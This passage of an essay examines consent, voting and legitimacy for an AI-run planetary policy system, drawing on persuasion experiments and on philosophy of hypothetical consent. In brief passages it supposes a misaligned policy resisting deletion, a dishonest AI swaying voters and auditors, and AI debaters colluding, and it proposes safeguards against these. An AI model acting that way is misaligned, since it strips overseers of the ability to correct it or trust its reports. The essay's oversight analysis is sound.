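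They also describe an option to "revert" by deleting the top-level policy and repeating the modelling, planning and examination. They consider this useful for malfunctions caused by bugs rather than for misalignment. That is a serious restriction, because a misaligned policy might interfere with an attempt to delete it. They don't specify who may order a reversal, or whether a stakeholder's change of mind would be a reason for one.

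An expiry date gives dissenters more power than a right to revert does. Suppose renewing a policy takes 60% of the votes. When its term ends, opponents with 41% can stop it by refusing to renew. If the policy instead runs until 60% vote to revert it, supporters with 41% can keep it running. A stakeholder who fears being outvoted should therefore want short terms, so that policies need regular approval to continue.

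Very short terms also cause problems. Weekly renewal would mean more than 1,500 votes over 30 years, and most voters would stop reading the reports. If each renewal had a 1% chance of failing by accident, the policy would have a 59% chance of lasting its first year. A term of a year or two, with a lower threshold for an emergency reversal, would avoid the worst problems of both long and short terms. The operators would also need a narrow caretaker policy, so that a vote to stop did not immediately remove the protection against other dangerous AI.

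Stopping a policy doesn't undo what it has done. The OAA's top-level policy might spend its early years building planetary-scale infrastructure. By the time of the first renewal, no deal would mean living with that infrastructure and without the system that runs it. Stakeholders might then renew because they had become dependent, even if they regretted having approved the policy. To prevent this, they could add a desideratum when they first approve it:

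*d*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *d*ᵢ(0) − ε for every stakeholder *i* and every renewal date *t*

Here *d*ᵢ(*t*) is how well stakeholder *i* would do if the policy stopped at time *t*, and ε is a small tolerance. The model checker could test this condition like any other. The condition would exclude some useful policies, because people come to depend on most good infrastructure, but it would keep refusal a practical option at later votes.

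### Voters who depend on the system's reports

Few stakeholders could judge a policy for the whole world without help. The reports they read would come from the same world model that produced the bargain, and AI systems would probably write much of the text. A proof that the policy meets its specification is relatively safe from rhetoric, because a verified program can check it. But voters would still have to decide whether the specification covers what they care about and whether to believe the forecast of life without a deal, and a persuasive AI could influence both judgements.

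In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such systems are. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. The platform randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for the position, without telling them which it was. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, participants rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

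The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
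|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In a fourth experiment, AI also raised more in real donations to Save the Children than canvassers did, by 14.7 pence out of a £1 bonus.

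The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

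These participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Stakeholders with more to lose and staff to advise them might be harder to persuade, and an honest report writer would not argue for a side. But the review has to work when the system is dishonest, and Hackenburg and colleagues list AI auditors among the people a misaligned system could persuade. They add that the companies supplying the AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it argues for, even if everyone has equal access to it.

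In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about a vote on deployment, because the persuasion only has to last until the vote, and the resulting policy could remain in place for decades after it fades.

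### Protecting the vote

Because the effects of persuasion can fade, a simple precaution would be to vote twice, several months apart, and deploy only if the policy passes both times. Short-lived persuasion would then have to succeed again, though the system's operators could repeat the briefing. The delay would be dangerous if a rival were close to building an unsafe AI.

Limits on the length and speed of AI briefings have more direct support, since they removed the AI's lead in the experiment. But participants also rated their own learning about 12 points lower when the AI was limited, which matters because a vote on a complicated policy needs informed voters. Written reports that everyone receives at the same time and can check at their own pace might preserve more of the information than a rapid private conversation.

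Independent reports would be most valuable on the status-quo trajectory, because a bleak forecast can change how the gains are divided and frighten people into accepting that division. The independent team would need its own evidence and model, or it would repeat the original's mistakes. Duplicating the whole world model is probably unrealistic, since Dalrymple expects it to be one of humanity's largest scientific projects. A smaller team could still test the few assumptions that most affect the result, such as the probability of catastrophe. Stakeholders who expect to lose should choose some of the team's members.

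Adversarial briefings would give each voter the best case against the policy as well as the case for it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, so their results don't show how much an opposing case would help. AI systems arguing both sides might collude. davidad thinks two unconstrained AI debaters become almost certain to collude as they become superintelligent, but that careful design and large groups of AI systems could make collusion very unlikely. By his reasoning, a pair of AI advocates is not enough, so the opposing brief should come from people, or from many separately built systems whose work people check.

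The operators could test these precautions before the real vote by asking the system to recommend a policy they know is harmful. They would show a sample of stakeholders the system's reports, along with the independent and opposing briefs, and reveal the deception afterwards. If most of the sample approved the harmful policy, a majority vote for the real policy would be little reason to deploy it.

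## Whether a predicted agreement can do the work of consent

Only some of the people an OAA policy affects would vote on it. For everyone else, the operators would have at most a prediction that they would agree. Such predictions are often wrong, but suppose one is right. A policy would put a monitoring chip in every powerful computer, including the one Leila uses for her design business. A model correctly predicts that she would agree, and nobody asks her. She would have had the chip even if someone had asked, so it isn't obvious what she has lost.

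### What consent does

If Leila agrees to the chip, she gives the technician permission to open her computer. Her agreement is also evidence that the chip is good for her. The operators respect her authority over her own affairs by asking her, and her answer makes her partly responsible for the result.

A predicted agreement is a poor substitute for permission. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as a power that has its normal effect only when people use it. Water that would have been available under other conditions doesn't help a thirsty person. Permission also comes with terms. Leila might agree for one year, provided the chip never reads her files, and she might later want to withdraw her permission, which she can't do if she never gave it.

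Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Taking the book can be a way of treating her badly even if you correctly predicted that she would have said yes.

Predictions are more useful as evidence of what benefits someone. People sometimes agree to things that harm them, so a good model of Leila's interests could be better evidence than her signature. But in a later article, Enoch argues that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal. If so, a model that made every decision correctly for Leila would still deprive her of the benefit of controlling her own life.

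Whether someone has the authority to make a decision is separate from whether the decision benefits them. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He understands the risk and insists. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though eating a little less salt doesn't threaten anything he cares about deeply. The decision is his to make, and a prediction that he would have decided differently under other conditions doesn't justify her refusal.

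Answerability matters most when a policy is a gamble. Suppose the chip gives Leila a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an expected gain of 7. If she accepts these odds and loses, she has a weak complaint against the operators. But if they accept the odds for her and she loses, she can reasonably ask them to compensate her, because they chose to expose her to the loss. Correctly predicting that she would have taken the same gamble may clear them of recklessness, but they still made the choice for her.

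### A contract nobody made

The best-known objection to relying on hypothetical agreement comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), which criticises Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asks what principles people would choose in an imaginary situation. Dworkin argued that a real contract is a reason for enforcing its terms, beyond the reasons people had for signing it. Someone who misjudged their own interests when they signed is still bound. A hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it adds no such reason.

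He describes two people playing poker who discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because she knows she is about to win. She would probably have agreed to abandon such hands if asked before the game. But this only shows that the rule is sensible, which her opponent could have argued without mentioning what she would have agreed to.

It also matters why somebody would have agreed. A person who badly wants to play a game might accept an unfavourable rule rather than miss out, and can later be glad that nobody proposed the rule. Many people affected by an OAA bargain would be in this position. In the earlier example of an AI race, the public would accept 10 units out of 100 because the race would give it nothing. Correctly predicting that the public would accept mostly shows how bad the alternative is.

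Predicted agreements also go out of date. In another of Dworkin's examples, an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court couldn't fairly make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Suppose the solver calculates that an island country would give up mining rights to its seabed for a small payment, and geologists then find rare metals there. The other parties could hold the country to the sale if it had signed, but not if the solver had only predicted that it would, which is a large difference for a policy that lasts decades.

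Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. The fact that the man would agree to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one, even if he later converts to a religion that condemns it. His will already inclined towards the transfusion when the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. An OAA could meet this condition if it had to act before anyone could reach Leila and it predicted what she would say that day. Predicting what she would say after a month of study doesn't meet it, because her will does not yet incline that way.

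A further problem is what Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument. Suppose the operators are permitted to install the chip because Leila would agree, and she would agree because it protects her from a catastrophe. Then it seems that the protection justifies the chip and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the justification.

Enoch replies that sometimes we need to know only what a person would choose, not why. An unconscious patient might want a transfusion out of fear of death, for her family's sake, or to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, just as a biologist may need to know that a substance dissolves in water but not what physical structure makes it soluble. The bargaining solver similarly uses the strength of a preference but not the reason for it.

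The reply is weaker when the prediction is about what somebody would accept if they were rational, because the operators must already have decided which reasons are good. If they believe Leila would accept the chip after thinking about it properly, they should give her their reasons and let her answer them.

### Good institutions and authority over people

If the chip protects Leila, installing it may be justified without her agreement. But this doesn't settle whether the operators have authority over her. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that philosophers often treat these two questions as one. Justifying a state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. To be legitimate, a state must have the exclusive right to impose duties on a particular person and enforce them.

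Simmons compares a state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable and offer excellent policies, but none of this gives it the right to insure you and send you the bill. It gets that right only by dealing with you, for example when you sign up. Following John Locke, Simmons argues that a state likewise gets such a right only through your free and informed consent.

A state can therefore be legitimate for some of its subjects and not for others. If seven of ten parties signed an OAA bargain, the operators would have authority over those seven but not over the other three, even if the three gained more than anyone else. The review vote wouldn't change this unless the three had agreed in advance to accept the majority's decision.

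Popularity can't stand in for consent either. Many social scientists call a regime legitimate if its subjects believe it is, but Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating them. This is a concern for a system that could write its own public briefings.

Schmidtz draws a similar distinction in *Justifying the State*, between justifying an institution by the goals it serves and justifying it by the process through which it arose. The solver's estimates of everyone's gains are relevant to the goals, but they can't show that the system arose through an acceptable process if most people took no part in one.

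By this standard, nearly every government lacks authority over most of its people, because they never consented to it, and Simmons accepts that conclusion. Anyone who thinks democracies have authority over all their residents has to reject his standard, and so cannot hold the OAA to it. But the usual reasons for accepting democratic authority include regular elections and equal votes, and unhappy residents can sometimes emigrate. The OAA's votes are weighted, and nobody could emigrate from a planetary system. So even on a weaker standard than Simmons's, the OAA would need more than correct predictions.

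### Agreement as a test of justice

Philosophers have often used hypothetical agreement for a different purpose. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant treated the social contract as a test for laws that doesn't require anyone to have made such a contract. In his view, a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, such as one that creates a hereditary ruling class. If they could agree to it, they should regard it as just, even if they would probably refuse when asked. For example, subjects can't call a war tax unjust merely because they think the war is unnecessary, but they can if some landowners have to pay it and others of the same rank are exempt.

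An OAA bargain could easily pass Kant's test. A ban on training any AI above a certain size would pass if it applied to everyone, and would fail if it exempted equally dangerous systems owned by the companies that signed the bargain. But a law can pass even if everyone would vote against it, so passing is not evidence that people agree. The test is also a standard for how a ruler should use authority, and it assumes the ruler already has it.

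John Rawls's test is more demanding. In his "original position", people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, wealth or tastes, so nobody can hold out for principles that favour their own advantages. The OAA's parties, by contrast, bargain with whatever power they have.

In the AI race example, Nash's rule gave the leading company 60 units, its rival 30 and the public 10. Suppose instead that the parties choose a division before learning which of the three they will be, with an equal chance of each. Every division of the 100 units gives them 33.3 on average, so anyone even slightly cautious will prefer equal shares.

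The OAA's designers could imitate Rawls by giving every party the same disagreement point. But the leading company would then do better by racing, so the operators could no longer truthfully predict that it would agree. Dworkin makes the related criticism that Rawls's ignorance condition stops people from proposing unfair principles but also changes which principles are in their interest. Before a race, it might be sensible to sell a bet on a long shot for twice its price, but this doesn't entitle anyone to take the ticket at that price when the horse is about to win.

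An agreement made under fair conditions can be a poor prediction of what real people would accept, because an accurate prediction has to include the effects of unequal power. The operators might want a result that is both fair and realistic, but one calculation can provide that only if power makes no difference to the result.

### What hypothetical agreement can justify

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends Rawls by limiting what his argument has to prove. In her view, hypothetical agreement can show that a principle is justified, because everyone has reason to accept what suitably idealised people would choose. It cannot show that citizens have a duty to obey or that a state may force them to. If somebody weeds your garden without asking, he can't make you pay $25 because you would have agreed to that price. "Only actual consent sanctions coercion," she writes,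 at least for theories that rest coercion on consent. (Stark calls justified principles "legitimate", but she does not mean that anyone has a right to enforce them.)

As Stark explains, Rawls argues that people have a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they have consented. He doesn't base the duty to obey on hypothetical agreement to political principles. If he is right, people could have a duty to comply with a just OAA system without ever agreeing to it. But the solver's finding that everyone gains compared with a race would not establish that the system is just.

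Stark also distinguishes between kinds of imagined agreement. Some theories, including Rawls's, build moral limits into the imagined situation. Others, including Gauthier's, assume only that the parties are rational and well informed. She compares people living under principles of the second kind to a shopkeeper who objects to a product but sells it to stay in business. They have a reason to go along with the principles, but they don't accept them for their own sake.

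A Nash bargain between AI companies and governments is like the shopkeeper's case. The OAA's prohibitions add moral limits, but if the parties also negotiated those, some may have accepted them only in exchange for something else. Even good moral reasons would not make participation voluntary. Stark points out that an operation performed on you against your will isn't voluntary, no matter how good your reasons were for having it.

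### When refusing would be wrong

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that someone can have authority over you without your actual consent. Usually, if you refuse to accept somebody's authority, they don't have it. Estlund argues that your refusal has no effect if refusing is morally wrong, and he calls this normative consent. For example, after a plane crash, a flight attendant organising help for the injured tells a passenger to do as she says. It would be wrong for him to refuse, so on Estlund's view she has authority over him even if he does.

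This argument fits inspection under the OAA well. A company about to build a dangerous AI would probably be wrong to refuse it, so refusing might not exempt the company. The argument fits the division of the gains much less well, because the public does nothing wrong by rejecting 10 units out of 100 and asking for more.

The solver's estimates of what each party wants also don't show whether that party ought to agree, which is what Estlund's argument depends on. A company could have a duty to accept inspection even if every simulation correctly predicted that it would refuse.

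Critics doubt that a duty to agree has the same effect as agreeing. It might be mean of Sam to refuse to sell his old bicycle to a neighbour who needs it to get to work, but that doesn't make the bicycle the neighbour's. Enoch thinks the Transitivity Argument is especially strong against Estlund. Injured passengers' need for help seems enough to explain why another passenger should obey the flight attendant, without adding that he should have consented.

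### Deep commitments and the right to decide

Enoch is more sympathetic to hypothetical consent in medicine than in politics. He compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. One would refuse because of her deep commitment to Christian Science, and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. Her refusal is part of how she understands herself, whereas the man may want to be rid of his fear.

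Enoch uses "nonalienation" for the interest in living by one's own deep commitments and "sovereignty" for having the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation but can't replace sovereignty.

On this view, a predicted refusal may be more useful to the OAA than a predicted agreement. If a model predicts that monitoring would violate a religious community's deepest commitments, the operators have a reason to change the policy before asking anyone. But the solver wouldn't distinguish between the two patients. Utility measures how strong a desire is, not how central it is to a person's life, so if both want equally strongly to avoid the transfusion, both could give the transfusion a utility of −50. To tell them apart, the elicitors would have to ask whether people endorse their desires or would be glad to lose them.

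This would give the operators a worrying power. If they classified Leila's dislike of monitoring as something like a fear of needles, they could disregard it and claim to be following her deeper values. Enoch himself acknowledges that people may not want the state to judge which of their commitments are deep.

Some corrections are harmless. Enoch discusses a composer who has apparently made a mistake in a score. Fixing it may respect her decision better than leaving it, but if she insists that it isn't a mistake, someone who changes the score can't claim to be respecting her final say. Similarly, the operators could correct an answer of 100 where Leila clearly meant 10, but they couldn't claim to be respecting her decision if they overrode an answer she stood by.

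In politics, Enoch is most confident that people care about sovereignty. He grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments counts in an arrangement's favour. But a ruler who governed that way without giving anyone a say would still be a dictator, and Enoch calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". An OAA would be close to this dictatorship without the agenda-setting stage and the vote, which give participants a say. Everyone else still depends on the predictions.

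### Predicting what patients would choose

When a patient can't consent to treatment, in many countries a relative or other surrogate tries to say what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that asked patients and their surrogates about the same hypothetical situations. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

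In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer-based patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey to estimate what treatment people with a patient's characteristics, such as age, sex and religion, usually want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested training a language model on the patient's own words instead, including emails, social media posts and records of earlier medical decisions.

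Park and colleagues' simulations give some support to the personal version, because interviews improved the simulated survey answers much more than demographics did. But the questions were about social attitudes, which may be easier to predict than a choice about life support.

In 2018 the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised one of several objections based on autonomy, arguing that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence. If 80% of Catholic women in their seventies would refuse a treatment, this doesn't show that a particular one would refuse it for reasons of her own. Training a model on her own writing partly answers this objection, because the prediction then draws on what she has said.

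Another objection is that autonomy means making a choice, not getting the treatment one would have chosen. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the predictor against such objections in 2022. The defence is strong because the patient cannot choose under any of the available methods. A doctor who refuses to use a predictor must rely on a relative's guess or a default treatment instead.

Some patients also care who decides. A woman might want her husband to decide even if a computer would be more accurate, because he will have to live with the result. Rid and Wendler's proposal can accommodate her if the predictor only advises him. Most patients in a survey that Wendler and colleagues published in 2016 supported using such a tool. Someone who signs a form, while still well, allowing doctors to rely on it has given actual consent to the method, though not to each treatment it selects.

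The case for predicting a patient's wishes doesn't carry over to most OAA stakeholders, because they are conscious and can answer questions. A doctor with a very accurate predictor would still have to ask a patient who was awake. Infants and future people are closer to the medical case because they can't answer, but they have left no emails from which a predictor could learn their values.

Doctors are supposed to act for the patient's good, but an AI company that helps run the solver has its own share of the gains at stake, like a surrogate who stands to inherit from the patient. Hospitals have reason to be careful with such surrogates even when they accurately predict what the patient would choose.

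Prediction could still help the operators decide whom to ask. Suppose a model covers 10,000 people and predicts that 300 would reject a policy. The operators could contact those 300 first and change the policy in response to their objections. They would also need to ask a random sample of the other 9,700, since the model will have missed some objectors.

### When nobody can get everyone's consent

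The strongest argument for going ahead without consent is that no alternative has it either. Continued AI development also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. If it has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, continuing it imposes 800 million expected deaths. A rule against imposing serious risks without unanimous consent would forbid both continued development and the OAA's policy to stop it. So the lack of consent alone isn't a decisive objection to the OAA.

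This argument exaggerates how hard it is to ask a very large number of people. About 640 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, and the elicitors are software that could talk to far more people than human interviewers could. The operators can't give each person a veto over a policy that covers everybody, so they might have to proceed after some people refuse. But that doesn't excuse them from asking.

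Kant also argued from necessity. As Simmons presents the argument, nobody's rights are secure without a state, so a person who stays outside one threatens everyone else, and each person has a duty to join. Simmons answers that a single person who refuses to join a secure society but respects its members' rights is only a minor threat. This is a good answer for Leila, who has no means of building a dangerous AI, but a poor one for a company with an enormous data centre, which could endanger everyone by itself.

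Even the strict Lockean view lets people resist those who would harm them. A coalition could therefore stop the company from building the dangerous AI without first getting authority over it, much as a bystander may stop a drunk person from driving. But this would not give the coalition a right to tax Leila or decide how the world uses AI for the next 30 years. Simmons adds that an institution doesn't gain a right to force unwilling people to take part just because it can't survive otherwise.

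Medical law draws a similar line between what is necessary and what is merely convenient. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a Canadian court excused a surgeon who found a dangerously diseased testicle during a hernia operation and removed it without waking the patient. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor sterilised a woman during a caesarean because tumours could have made a later pregnancy dangerous. Another Canadian court held the doctor liable, since the danger wasn't immediate and the doctor could have waited and asked her.

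An OAA policy could contain both urgent decisions and decisions that can wait. Stopping a training run that will finish next week may be necessary. Settling who owns the profits from advanced AI is important, but people could usually discuss it after the immediate danger had passed. Because the OAA bargains over whole policies, the urgent decisions seem to justify the rest. The operators could avoid this by putting emergency measures into a narrow, short-lived policy and leaving the division of profits for a later agreement.

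The strength of an appeal to necessity also depends on who makes it. If the companies in the coalition are causing the emergency by racing, they can't simply plead that they have no choice, because they could reduce the danger by stopping. Governments and citizens who can't stop the race alone have a better claim to necessity.

The need for a decision does support using a fair procedure. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for two patients with equal needs and equal chances of recovery. A lottery is fair because it gives both patients the same chance of getting the ventilator. The patient who loses has not agreed to go without, and it would be cruel for the hospital to tell her family that she had. Similarly, people who lose from an OAA policy could receive an honest explanation of why somebody had to decide and how the procedure took their interests into account, but it would be false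 to tell them that they had agreed.

### Contractualist approaches to AI alignment

Some recent work on AI alignment takes fairness as its main aim and is contractualist, meaning that it judges principles by whether people could justify them to one another. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that developers need to justify how AI systems behave to the people those systems affect. Following a user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, doesn't settle what an AI should do when several people make competing claims on it. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes and that people with different moral beliefs might be able to accept.

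This account doesn't need everyone to have consented, so it avoids Dworkin's objection, but it depends heavily on the process being fair. If an OAA bargain gave the public 10 units because a company could threaten to race, it would be hard to call that fair to the public's claims, even if the public did better than it would have without a deal. An assembly with a real share of the bargaining weight, or a fallback that didn't depend on winning the race, would bring the OAA closer to what Gabriel and Keeling want.

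In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine, Franklin and colleagues use predicted agreement more directly. They start from the idea that AI systems should act on agreements that the people affected would endorse under the right conditions. Reaching such agreements takes time and effort, so they suggest that AI systems approximate them with a range of shortcuts, trading some accuracy for speed.

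For example, a hospital robot waiting for a lift can normally follow the rule that whoever arrives first goes first. If a nurse arrives with a bleeding patient, the robot can work out that everyone in the queue would agree to let them through, and it would be unreasonable to stop and ask. Enoch discusses a similar case, in which someone gently wakes a stranger on a train at the last stop because the stranger would almost certainly want it. In both cases the stakes are low, and anyone who objects can say so immediately.

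A planetary policy differs from the lift in both respects. A wrong prediction could harm millions of people for decades, and they might have no quick way to correct it. A system that matched its effort to the stakes would therefore have good reason to ask people here. At $5 per conversation with an AI elicitor, questioning a random sample of 100,000 people would cost $500,000, and questioning eight billion would cost $40 billion. Even the larger sum might be reasonable for a policy that would govern everyone on Earth, although some people would still say no.
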